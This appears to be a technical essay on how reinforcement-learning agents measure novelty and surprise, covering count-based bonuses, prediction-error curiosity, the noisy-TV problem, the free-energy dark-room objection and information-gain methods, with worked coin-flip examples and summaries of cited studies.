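Random static keeps scoring as novel on all these measures. A frame of 84 × 84 pixels, each black or white, can take about 10^2,124 forms. If an agent watched two billion frames of static, the chance of even one exact repeat would be far below one in 10^2,000, so every frame would have a count of 1 and get the full bonus. Measuring distance between raw pixels doesn't help either. Two frames of static differ in about 3,528 of their 7,056 pixels, give or take a hundred or so, so each new frame is about equally far from everything in memory. *BR-NS* (Salehi and Coninx, 2021) warns more generally that nearest neighbours become less meaningful as the number of dimensions grows.

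A pseudo-count can avoid the problem if its density model ignores irrelevant differences between observations. For example, if a model learns a separate probability of white for each pixel, the pseudo-count of another frame of static is practically zero after 100 frames, but about 141 after a million, by which point the bonus has fallen to 0.08. But a black-and-white photograph shown for the first time would then also get a pseudo-count of about 141, because every arrangement of black and white pixels is equally familiar to this model. A model that recognised faces and furniture would distinguish the photograph from the static, but only because its design or training had made it sensitive to those differences.

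In random network distillation, which differences count as novel depends on how the predictor generalises. Each frame of static is a new input, so the prediction error falls only if training on earlier frames generalises to new ones. Every novelty measure needs a rule for which differences matter, and choosing that rule requires much of the judgement about what is worth exploring that the measure was supposed to provide.

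Some recent methods learn the rule from experience. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, treat two states as different if it takes many steps to get from one to the other. In a spiral maze, two cells on either side of a wall are close on the map but far apart by this measure. They define the distance from x to y as

d(x, y) = log [p(y → y) / p(x → y)]

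where p(x → y) is the probability of being in y at a later time after starting from x, with nearer times weighted more heavily. A neural network estimates the distance by learning to tell states that really followed x from states drawn at random. The bonus is the distance to the new state from the nearest state in the episode's memory.

They tested the method in a grid world where the agent must find a key and open a door, and added random noise to every observation so that no two were identical. NovelD, a leading method that rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode, did well without the noise but failed completely with it. The temporal method still performed strongly. Fresh noise in one frame doesn't help predict which frame comes later, so using it would not help the network.

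The method assumes that differences matter only if they affect how the agent gets from one state to another. That is reasonable for finding a door. But a screen showing unrelated photographs in random order should score about as low as static, even if the agent could learn a lot from the photographs, because none of them helps to predict the next. The distances come from the agent's own experience, so they also depend on how it has been moving.

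Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, make the measure of novelty depend on the task. They start from the bisimulation metric, an existing measure that treats two states as similar if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states, so a change of wallpaper makes no difference. However, the largest distance between states is at most a constant times the largest difference in their rewards. Until the agent finds a reward, every distance is therefore zero and all states look equally familiar, just when the agent most needs guidance.

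Liang and colleagues' remedy replaces actual rewards with random draws from the range of rewards a network predicts for each state. These draws differ even where the true reward is always zero, which keeps the average distance above zero. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated robot-arm tasks and mazes. They also prove that states remain distinguishable without rewards, but the guaranteed separation comes from randomness in the predictions, so the agent cannot use it to identify which unrewarded states lead towards the goal.

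## Prediction error as a measure of surprise

To use prediction error as a measure of surprise, an agent needs a model that forecasts what it will see next. For a forecast x̂ and an observation x, the usual measure is the squared error:

error = ‖x − x̂‖²

Squared prediction error is closely related to surprisal. Suppose the model's belief about x is a bell curve centred on x̂ with a fixed width σ. The surprisal of x, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density at x, is then the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. For this reason, *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines its curiosity reward as surprisal and calculates it as squared error.

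### Rewarding a model's mistakes

The earliest in a series of curious machines, which Schmidhuber (2010) dates to 1990, received an intrinsic reward proportional to its own prediction errors. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes how it worked. A world model learned to predict the next input from the current input and action, while a controller chose the actions. The controller received a reward whenever the world model was wrong. Since the model learned from the same mistakes, a situation that the controller kept returning to usually became predictable and stopped producing rewards. The controller then got "bored" and moved on to something the model still predicted badly. Another part of the network learned to estimate the size of the next error, so the controller could seek out errors in advance.

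Schmidhuber also identified the main flaw. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, and the controller keeps receiving rewards even though the model cannot improve. The 1991 system therefore rewarded improvements in the model's predictions instead of its errors.

The test streams show how serious the flaw is. Suppose the agent's forecast for each bit is the probability it gives to a 1. In the fair-coin stream (b), the forecast is always 0.5, so every flip has a squared error of 0.25 and a surprisal of 1 bit. An agent without the seed gets the same error and surprisal on the keyed stream (d). On the constant stream (a), both are 0 once the agent expects zeros.

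In the unknown-bias stream (c), let p be the coin's true probability of heads and p̂ the agent's forecast. The average squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p̂ − p)²

The first term is the coin's variance, which more data cannot reduce. The second comes from the agent's ignorance of the bias and shrinks as it learns. For a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the error starts at 0.25 and falls towards 0.09. After 100 flips it averages about 0.091, so 99% of the remaining reward comes from noise.

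An agent that could switch between the streams would end up watching (b) or (d), where it can learn nothing. It would watch a biased coin less as it learned the bias. The error can't distinguish (b) from (c) at the start either, because the first flip scores 0.25 in both.

### Predicting only what the agent can affect

Cameras make the problem worse because much of what they record is unpredictable and irrelevant. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error in predicting pixels stays high, although the leaves don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to predict what it controls and anything else that can affect it, such as a vehicle someone else is driving, and to ignore the leaves.

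To achieve this, they trained a neural network to guess the agent's actions from their results. The network converts the images before and after an action, sₜ and sₜ₊₁, into lists of numbers called features, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁). From these it guesses the action aₜ. Moving leaves don't help with the guess, so training does not push the features to record them. A second network then predicts the next features from the current features and the action, and its error is the intrinsic reward:

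rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the size of the reward.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze from the video game Doom, where the only task reward was for finding a vest at least 270 steps from the start. They replaced 40% of each image with random static. The program with learned features still scored perfectly, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled, although it had solved the same maze without the static. They then removed the static and moved the start to 350 steps from the vest. The program with learned features scored perfectly in 66% of runs, and the pixel version never succeeded.

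The features can also leave out too much, which Burda and colleagues list as a possible drawback. Guessing the agent's own action may not require any information about a vehicle that someone else is driving, even if the vehicle is about to hit the agent. Similarly, an agent that only watches the coin flips in the test streams has no influence over them, so its features could ignore the unknown-bias coin as well as the fair one.

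A different failure occurred when the reward ran out. Pathak and colleagues trained a program on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* using only curiosity, then moved it to the third level, where it travelled an average distance of 319. After further curiosity-only training on that level, it travelled only 98. They explain that the program could not get past a difficult point and had already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward and its behaviour gradually deteriorated.

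### The noisy-TV experiment

Burda and colleagues tested prediction-error curiosity in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving the programs any reward from the game. Programs that used Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. They also tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works well in games partly because designers arrange games to lead players to new things.

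They did not see programs fixate on randomness in these games, so they built a virtual maze of nine rooms to test for it. Each program started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Programs rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Programs that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time.

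Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, both with Pathak's features and with features from a fixed random network. In some of the longer runs, the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, though they also had a task reward to find.

Pathak's features had coped with static that appeared regardless of the agent's actions, but they fail here because the agent can change the channel. A change of picture is good evidence that the agent has done so, and the network that guesses actions learns to use it. Because this network converts each image into features separately, it can detect a change only if different channels have different features. But the next channel is random, so the second network can't predict those features, and the agent can earn a reward at any time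 by changing the channel.

### Four sources of error

An environment need not be random to trap an agent in this way. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The quantity it is predicting is random.
- The predictor lacks necessary information or is too simple to represent the pattern.
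- The training procedure fails to find the best predictor, although the network could represent it.

Only the part of prediction error caused by a shortage of examples is useful as an exploration bonus, but the agent observes only the total error. Early in the unknown-bias stream, the error comes from both a shortage of examples and randomness. In the keyed stream, a small network may be too simple to run the generator. A larger network could contain both the generator and the seed, but training would not find the seed. Both networks would have a squared error of 0.25.

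Random network distillation makes the target deterministic and uses a predictor that can represent it. Other researchers still predict what happens next, but have tried to remove the noise from the error.

### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, give the forecasting network a second output, σ̂², which estimates how much each quantity will vary at random. The reward is

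(x − x̂)² − ησ̂²

averaged over everything the network predicts, where η controls how much of the estimated noise to subtract. They train both outputs to minimise

(x − x̂)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²

Raising σ̂² reduces the weight of a large error in the first term but increases the second term. When λ is 1, the total is lowest if σ̂² equals the average squared error. For the fair coin, σ̂² therefore settles at 0.25, and if η is also 1, the reward falls to zero.

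Mavor-Parker and colleagues first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. Each 0 was followed by the same image again, and each 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. With ordinary prediction error, rewards stayed much larger for the random pairs. With the noise subtracted, rewards for the two kinds of pair eventually became about equal. The researchers then placed agents in grid worlds of four or six rooms, with a noisy television that the agents could trigger. Only the agents that subtracted the noise explored much of these worlds.

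The method depends on σ̂² measuring only the noise in the environment, not the agent's own ignorance. On the first flip of the unknown-bias coin, the agent predicts 0.5 and should expect a squared error of 0.25. The actual squared error is also 0.25, so the reward is zero, just as it is for a fair coin. With η set to 1, any agent that correctly anticipates its average error gets an average reward of zero, however much it has left to learn. The average reward is positive only if the network underestimates its error. It may do so in unfamiliar places, but the formula does not guarantee it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues dropped some standard penalty terms from training because the terms did not improve results, and suggest that these terms may have absorbed some reducible uncertainty.

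Learnable but difficult patterns cause a related problem. While the predictions are still poor, σ̂² can rise to match the error and remove the reward. The agent may then leave before it has practiced enough to learn the pattern.

### Explaining outcomes in hindsight

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the amount of noise. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die will land on 6, and loses. The bettor could not have predicted the loss, but can now infer that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5, which makes the loss obvious. Someone who did not know the rules could not make that inference and might learn from more bets.

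Their method treats each outcome as a fixed function of the state, the action and a hidden variable z that contains all the chance involved. One network infers z after seeing the outcome. Another tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z. The reward is

(1/λ) × reconstruction error + dependence

where "dependence" measures how much information z carries about the state and action, and λ sets the balance between the terms.

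If the reward used only the reconstruction error, z could copy the outcome. Every reconstruction would be perfect, and the agent would get no reward, even for events it could learn to predict. The dependence term prevents this, because a copy of a predictable outcome carries information about the state and action that produced it. For the fair coin, z can be the result of the flip, which is unrelated to anything the agent saw or did beforehand, so both terms are zero.

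Jarrett and colleagues added this method to BYOL-Explore, a successful exploration program based on prediction error. In one maze, random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. BYOL-Explore kept choosing to do nothing, and random network distillation also did much worse than usual. The hindsight version explored as well as it did without the noise. In a version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that sometimes repeats the player's last action instead of using the new one, the hindsight version explored most of the rooms without any reward from the game, while BYOL-Explore made almost no progress.

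Jarrett and colleagues also used the Atari game *Bank Heist*, which has its own noisy TV. Banks reappear in random places and bombs explode unpredictably, so an agent can keep generating prediction errors by dropping bombs and moving between mazes. The hindsight version scored far higher than BYOL-Explore. These differences are large, but most of the experiments used only three runs per method, and a wider comparison on ten games used one.

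The method also has theoretical support. If λ is small enough, the reward is never less than the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the environment's true behaviour and the agent's model of it, and it can fall to zero when the model is perfect. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the environment exactly and that training finds the best solution, so an agent with too simple a network or poor training could still become trapped. The guarantee also does not strictly apply to the working program, because the program has to estimate the dependence term and its estimate is on average no higher than the true value.

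### The dark-room problem

An agent that seeks to minimise surprise has the opposite problem, because it would choose the constant stream from the four test streams and never leave. This is a problem for the free-energy principle, a theory of brain function developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which holds that living things act to keep their surprisal low. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, so reducing it limits how high surprisal can be. Critics object that an animal following this principle should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas real animals play and explore.

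*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, argues that the free-energy principle is wrong if surprise depends only on how often raw sensations occur, because the best strategy would then be to shut them out. If surprise depends instead on how the agent interprets the world, Thornton argues, the principle is close to empty, because almost any behaviour could count as reducing surprise.

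Thornton illustrates this with camera robots at a football stadium, which all minimise surprise and all see a patch of pink. One robot bases its probabilities on neighbouring pixels and assigns plain colour a low probability, so it moves away until it finds a tartan flag. Another uses knowledge of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. A dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, but the theory concerns H(s | m), the average surprisal under the agent's model m. An animal whose model predicts a rich, changing environment will find a dark room surprising and leave. Animals that evolved to live in caves have models that predict darkness.

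A calculation with the test streams partly supports this reply. Suppose an agent's fixed model gives every bit a 90% chance of being 1. A constant stream of 0s has a surprisal of 3.3 bits per observation, while the fair-coin stream averages 1.7 bits, so the agent prefers the coin. But a constant stream of 1s has a surprisal of only 0.15 bits per observation, so the agent would prefer it to both, even though it is as monotonous as the stream of 0s. To prefer variety, an agent needs a model that predicts change over time, and Friston argues that the models of animals in a changing world must have this property.

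Some of the agent's expectations must also resist learning, because an agent that revised its whole model to fit its surroundings would soon expect the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) suggests that some expectations are innate, such as aversions to dehydration and low blood sugar. An animal that expects to stay hydrated will eventually have to leave a room without water.

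Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, agrees that the dark room does not attract creatures like us, but this leaves open how we came to have the expectations that make it unattractive. Friston answers that evolution selects the models with the lowest average free energy, but Clark points out that many different animals live successfully in the same wood. Friston's reply defeats the simple objection that the theory sends every animal into a dark room. However, the theory then predicts where an animal will go only if we already know what the animal expects. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as several related concerns, including whether such a general theory has enough empirical content.

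The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the dark-room objection, concluding that "There's more to life than that", and a 2026 review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers that surprise depends on the model. Others have replied that agents leave the dark room because they are optimistic about finding information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that, by this reasoning, an agent that entered a dark room expecting to do well there would also count as "optimistic".

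The 2013 article treats why an animal leaves a dark room and why it explores as separate questions. Answering the first does not answer the second, since a thirsty animal could walk to a familiar stream, drink and return to its room without learning anything new.

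## Information gain: surprise as a change of belief

Information gain scores an observation by how far it moves the agent's beliefs. If an agent has a prior p(θ) over the parameters θ of its model, and observing x turns this into a posterior p(θ | x), then

gain(x) = D(p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ)) = Σ p(θ | x) log₂ [p(θ | x) / p(θ)]

An integral replaces the sum when θ can take any value in a range, as the bias of a coin can.

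The first flip has a surprisal of 1 bit in both coin streams, but the information gain differs. An agent watching the fair-coin stream already knows that the coin is fair, so the flip changes none of its beliefs and the gain is 0. An agent watching the unknown-bias stream starts with a uniform prior, and after one head it considers high biases more likely than low ones. Its gain is 1 − 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.28 bits. After n flips, the average gain from the next one falls to about 0.72/n bits, which is 0.007 bits after 100 flips.

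That average covers outcomes with very different gains. Suppose the first 100 flips included 90 heads. Another head has a surprisal of 0.16 bits and a gain of 0.0009 bits, while a tail has a surprisal of 3.2 bits and a gain of 0.058 bits. The agent learns much more from the tail, but even that gain is tiny compared with the tail's surprisal.

Information gain also separates twenty heads from a mixed sequence, and it is higher for twenty heads, whereas surprisal is higher for the mixed sequence. The agent that gave a two-headed coin a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 is about 99% sure of it after twenty heads, a gain of 13.1 bits. A mixed sequence rules the two-headed coin out, but the agent already thought it very unlikely, so the gain is only about 0.0001 bits.

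### Expected information gain

An agent that is choosing where to look has to estimate the gain before it makes the observation. It can average gain(x) over the outcomes it considers possible, and Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. Since p(θ | x)/p(θ) equals p(x | θ)/p(x), the average is

expected gain = Σ p(x, θ) log₂ [p(x | θ) / p(x)] = H(x) − Σ p(θ) H(x | θ)

where the first sum runs over all combinations of x and θ. H(x) is the entropy of the agent's prediction. The term after the minus sign is the entropy that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the parameters. Information theorists call the difference the mutual information between the observation and the parameters.

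We can check the shortcut on the drawer with an ordinary coin and a two-headed coin. Before the toss, the agent expects heads with probability 3/4, so the entropy of the toss is 0.81 bits. If the agent knew which coin it held, the entropy would be 1 bit for the ordinary coin and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.31 bits. Calculating it directly gives the same result, because heads yields 0.08 bits and occurs three times in four, while tails yields 1 bit and occurs the rest of the time. For the first flip of the unknown-bias coin, the shortcut gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, and for the fair coin it gives 1 − 1 = 0.

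A large gain can be too unlikely to be worth waiting for. The agent with the 1-in-10,000 prior might gain 13.1 bits from twenty flips, but it expects to gain only about 0.0015 bits, because the coin is almost certainly fair.

Some papers define information gain as the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. One is *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of learning agents. This measure has the same average as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the two can differ widely for a single observation. After thirteen heads, the agent with the 1-in-10,000 prior gives the two-headed coin a probability of 45%. The entropy of its beliefs has risen by 0.99 bits, so by the entropy definition it has lost information. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 5.0 bits, which better reflects how much the agent has changed its mind. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, rejected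 the entropy difference as a measure of surprise because it can be negative.

### From designing experiments to television snow

BALD, a popular method for choosing training data, selects the data point with the highest expected information gain about a model's parameters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the method to the statistician Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the information that experiments provide.

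Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, applied the idea to agents that move around. They asked how an agent could most quickly learn the statistics of an environment in which actions have random results. They answered that, in theory, the agent should choose the sequence of actions with the highest expected information gain, and they used reinforcement learning to look for such sequences. Planning a whole sequence matters because an agent may have to walk down a familiar corridor, learning nothing, to reach a door it has never opened.

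Baldi proposed information gain as a theory of surprise, and he and Laurent Itti later tested the theory on where people look. He started from a puzzle about the random "snow" on a television with no signal. By Shannon's measure, snow carries more information than any programme because every pixel is unpredictable, yet it is boring to watch.

Baldi answers that snow is surprising only when it begins. The viewer was expecting a programme, and the snow might mean a storm, an earthquake, a toddler playing with the controls or a military coup. Within a few seconds the viewer switches to a model of random pixels. Further frames barely change the viewer's beliefs, so each frame's information gain is close to zero, although its surprisal is still very high.

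Baldi used the divergence in the opposite order, D(prior ‖ posterior), which gives the first flip of the unknown-bias coin 0.44 bits instead of 0.28. The order matters less as learning proceeds, because the two divergences are almost equal when beliefs change only slightly. With either order, the gain per coin flip falls roughly as 1/n, and Baldi found the same rate for an agent estimating the mean of noisy measurements.

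### When surprisal and information gain agree

Rearranging the definition of information gain shows how it relates to surprisal:

gain(x) = s(x) − Σ p(θ | x) log₂ [1 / p(x | θ)]

The last term is the surprisal x would have if the agent knew the parameters, averaged over the posterior. Information gain is therefore the part of the surprisal that comes from not knowing the parameters.

If every hypothesis predicts exactly one outcome, the last term is zero and the two measures are equal. Suppose an agent with unlimited computing power watches the keyed stream and knows the generator but not the 128-bit seed. Each seed determines every bit, so the first bit rules out about half the seeds, and its surprisal and information gain are both 1 bit. The fair coin is the opposite extreme, because knowing its parameters does not help predict the flips and all of the surprisal is noise.

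Modirshanechi and colleagues derive a similar relation in their taxonomy, using Baldi's order. They show that information gain can't be calculated from surprisal alone, because it depends on the agent's whole belief distribution. They call two measures indistinguishable if one always rises when the other does. An experimenter measuring people's pupils, for example, could never tell which of the two the pupils were responding to. Surprisal is indistinguishable from one minus the probability of the outcome, but not from information gain.

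They sort their 18 definitions into four categories. Surprisal and prediction error belong to the first, which measures how badly the agent predicted the observation. Information gain belongs to another. Of the remaining two, one concerns the possibility that the world has changed, and the other concerns the agent's confidence in its beliefs.

The main measure of change is the Bayes factor surprise, which is the probability of the observation under the agent's original prior divided by its probability under the agent's current beliefs. For the agent that has seen 90 heads in 100 flips, the original prior gave tails a probability of 1/2 and the current beliefs give 11/102, so a tail scores 4.6 and a head scores 0.56. If the agent thought there was a 1% chance that someone had swapped the coin just before this flip, seeing a tail would raise that to about 4.5%.

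Confidence-corrected surprise compares the agent's current beliefs with the beliefs an agent with a uniform prior would form from the latest observation alone. A confident agent therefore scores higher than an uncertain one when an observation contradicts its beliefs.

Only some experiments can distinguish the measures in people. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the Bayes factor surprise and surprisal are indistinguishable whenever the original prior makes all outcomes equally likely. They list 13 kinds of task used to study surprise, and 11 meet this condition.

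### Knowledge-seeking agents

The special case in which surprisal and information gain are equal explains an early failure in the theory of ideal agents. A knowledge-seeking agent values only learning about its environment. Laurent Orseau's first version, from 2011, sought observations with high entropy. This works well in a deterministic environment, because anything the agent can't predict must reveal something about which environment it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that the agent eventually behaves optimally in every deterministic environment that a program can simulate.

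If the environment contains randomness, entropy no longer measures what the agent can learn. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau said that the agent might mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced entropy with expected information gain. Their agent considers all computable environments, including random ones, and uses Solomonoff's prior, which favours environments with short programs. They prove that the agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take.

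These agents are theoretical, because no program can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. They are useful mainly for separating problems with the measure from problems with a particular implementation. Orseau and colleagues show that expected information gain solves the noisy-TV problem for an agent with an ideal prior and unlimited computing power, both of which real agents lack.

### Approximations in neural networks

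A neural network may have thousands or millions of weights, and calculating an exact posterior over all of them is usually impossible. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated it by giving each weight its own bell curve, with a mean and a width. When the network sees the result of an action, the program works out how the curves would shift and uses the size of the shift as its intrinsic reward:

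intrinsic reward = D(q_new ‖ q_old)

where q_old and q_new are the sets of curves before and after the update.

Houthooft and colleagues tested the method on simulated control tasks in which the program received a task reward only on success. In one, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill had to rock back and forth to escape a valley. Programs that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, and neither did programs that received a bonus for prediction error. Programs that received the information-gain bonus succeeded in most cases. They also tried computing the divergence in the opposite order and saw no significant difference.

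The approximation has two weaknesses as a measure of information. It treats the weights as independent, although learning about one often gives information about another. It also counts changes in the weights even when they don't affect the program's predictions. Houthooft and colleagues then divide each gain by a typical gain from recent attempts. This keeps the bonus at a convenient size, but a program that has nearly finished learning can still receive large rewards for very small gains.

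Another common approach trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks stand in for the hypotheses, and the formula for expected gain becomes

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If one network gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5. The disagreement is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and a flip should show which network is right. If both give 0.5, the disagreement is zero. The measure therefore correctly assigns no information gain to a coin that all the networks have learned is fair.

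Networks can also agree when they are all ignorant. Young demonstrated this with a noisier version of the two-machine example, in which the second machine prints the hidden bit correctly only 90% of the time. Training data from the first machine contain no information about the bit, so the expected gain from looking at the second machine stays at 0.53 bits. When Young trained groups of eight small networks on this problem, their disagreement fell from about 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end. Every network had learned to predict 50:50, the best available prediction, so their disagreement no longer indicated that there was something to find out.

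Young also analysed simple linear models with more parameters than data points, where training does not lead to a single best answer. The models then disagree because of their random starting weights. Doubling the size of these weights quadruples the variance between the models' predictions, even though the data and what can be learned from them stay the same. These two cases are extremes, and networks in practical use usually fall between them. But the results show that disagreement measures information gain only if the group of networks represents the hypotheses that the data leave open, which ordinary training does not ensure.

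### Noise that the agent does not recognise

Baldi's viewer gets bored with snow because the viewer can switch to a model of random pixels. More generally, an agent stops gaining information from noise only once it knows that the source is noise, and learning this can take a long time.

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent suspects that each flip depends on the previous ten. There are 1,024 possible histories of ten flips, so the agent gives each its own unknown bias, with a uniform prior. Over a million flips, the agent sees each history about 977 times and learns, to within a few percentage points, that heads follows it half the time. The information gain from its initial beliefs to its final ones is about 3.9 bits per history, or roughly 4,000 bits in total.

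Other agents could watch the same million flips and gain far less:

| What the agent believes at the start | Total information gain |
|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0 bits |
| Even odds that the coin is fair or that flips depend on the last ten | about 1 bit |
| The coin has a single unknown bias | about 9 bits |
| Each flip depends on the last ten, in an unknown way | about 4,000 bits |

One can defend the 4,000 bits as genuine learning. The agent began with 1,024 open questions and answered them all, and finding out that a pattern does not exist counts as learning. The gain per flip also falls to less than 0.001 bits by the end, whereas a reward for prediction error would never fall, so an agent with a more rewarding alternative would eventually leave.

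But how long this takes depends on the size of the model. If the agent considered histories of twenty flips, it would have over a million biases to learn. After a million flips, it would have seen more than 90% of the histories at most twice, so the coin would still look nearly as promising as it did at the start. A large neural network that begins with no preference for simple explanations could have the same problem. The second row of the table suggests that an agent can avoid this by taking seriously the possibility of pure noise, because it then recognises noise quickly and stops gaining information.

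### Priors, misleading evidence and computing power

*AIXIjs* describes knowledge as an objective quantity "up to a choice of model class and prior". That choice can greatly change the expected information gain, even among agents that make the same prediction. For example, suppose three agents all give a coin's next flip a 50% chance of being heads. The first is certain that the coin is fair, so it expects to gain 0 bits from seeing the flip. The second has a uniform prior over the coin's bias and expects 0.28 bits. The third is sure that the coin always lands the same way but doesn't know which, so it expects 1 bit.

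An agent that only watches can usually correct a poor prior with enough data, provided the prior did not rule out the truth, but one that chooses its own observations may never collect that data. Suppose its prior about a coin is as confident as if it had already seen about 2,000 flips, half of them heads. Its expected gain from another flip is then about 0.0004 bits, nearly 800 times less than under the uniform prior. If the coin is two-headed, a few dozen flips would be very informative, but an agent with other options would have no reason to make them.

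Information gain also doesn't always bring the agent closer to the truth. Suppose a fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row, and the agent with the 1-in-10,000 prior gains 13.1 bits by becoming almost certain that the coin has two heads. The next flip is tails, which proves the agent wrong and gives it another 6.7 bits. It has gained nearly 20 bits in total and once again believes that the coin is fair. The agent expects such runs to be rare, so they barely affect its expected gain. They matter more if someone else controls the evidence, because an agent rewarded for each change of belief is rewarded for being misled as well as for being corrected.

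The formula also assumes that the agent works out all the consequences of what it sees. For the ideal agent watching the keyed stream, almost every bit halves the number of possible seeds until one is left. It gains about 128 bits from little more than 128 observations, and can then predict the stream perfectly. An actual agent cannot check so many seeds, and if it treats the stream as a fair coin, it gains nothing. The information the data imply can therefore differ from what this agent can learn from them, and its choices should be guided by what it can learn.

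### Forecasting one's own learning

Bickford Smith and colleagues focus on a different weakness of expected information gain. The agent calculates the gain by using its current model to simulate future observations and what it would learn from them. If the model is poor, the forecast may be too. The calculation also assumes exact Bayesian updating, but the agent may learn by some other method.

The unknown-bias coin shows how large the error can be. Before the first flip, the formula gives 0.28 bits, which can be read as a forecast of how much less uncertain the agent's predictions will be after unlimited flips. The true reduction is 0 if the coin is fair, because the agent's predictions will not become any more certain, and 0.92 bits if the coin lands heads 99 times in 100. However, 0.28 bits is exactly how much the agent will learn about the bias from the first flip, whichever side comes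 up.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with simple models. BALD was better at estimating how much a model would learn about its parameters from the next observation than how much the model's predictions would improve in the long run. They suggest this explains why BALD chose more useful training data than a rule based on the model's current uncertainty, even where current uncertainty was the better estimate of long-run improvement. Programs that select their training data usually look only one or a few steps ahead, so they need the short-run estimate.

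They also criticise the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty for the two terms in the formula. Researchers use "aleatoric" both for randomness in the source and for whatever uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data. Suppose a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, and the agent's model allows only for a fixed bias. The source contains no randomness, yet the agent will settle on a bias of 1/2 and remain uncertain by 1 bit per flip forever. Its information gain will fall towards zero without it ever detecting the pattern. Baldi made the related point that an agent may not have a good model even when the data hold little further surprise for its class of models.

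Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two labels with a more explicit calculation. It starts from the decision the agent has to make and the loss from getting it wrong, and measures how much a specific plan for collecting data would reduce the expected loss. This is more demanding than a single formula for information gain, but it shows what the agent is uncertain about and which data would help.

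### Surprise over many observations

In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that information gain makes an experienced agent stubborn. Their example is Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lasted unusually long for a particle of its kind. They argue that physicists had so much earlier data on particle lifetimes that one more observation would barely have changed a standard Bayesian posterior, and information gain would have missed a major discovery.

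The objection is correct for a narrow model. After 10,000 flips of a fair coin, an agent that is estimating a single fixed bias gains only about 0.00007 bits from another flip. If someone then swaps in a two-headed coin, the agent will take a long time to notice. But if it allows a 1-in-10,000 chance that such a swap has just happened, twenty heads in a row will convince it. A physicist who considers it possible that a new kind of particle exists can learn a great deal from one long-lived specimen. Agents are slow to change their beliefs in these cases when their models leave out the right hypothesis, which remains a practical problem because nobody can list every hypothesis in advance.

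Wang and colleagues propose watching a whole batch of observations instead. They estimate the mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs from the first n observations, then again after m more:

surprise = Î(n + m) − Î(n)

A theorem gives the range in which this difference should normally fall. A result below the range suggests that learning has stalled or that the data have become noisier. A result above it may mean less noise, a new discovery, or exploration that has outpaced checking.

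They tried the measure on a system that outputs the last digit of a whole number, starting with 100 observations. During ordinary exploration the measure stayed within its range. It fell below that range when the program observed the same number 100 times or when random digits replaced the true outputs. It rose above the range when previously random outputs began to follow the rule. The surprisal and Bayesian measures they used for comparison fluctuated or drifted without a clear threshold.

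They then simulated ten mobile sensors mapping pollution that spread and changed over time. The program used their measure to adjust how widely the sensors explored, and to separate old data from new when the relation between place and pollution seemed to have changed. Adding the measure to existing ways of choosing where to sample reduced the average error by 24% to 76%. Without it, those methods did worse even with two and a half times as many samples.

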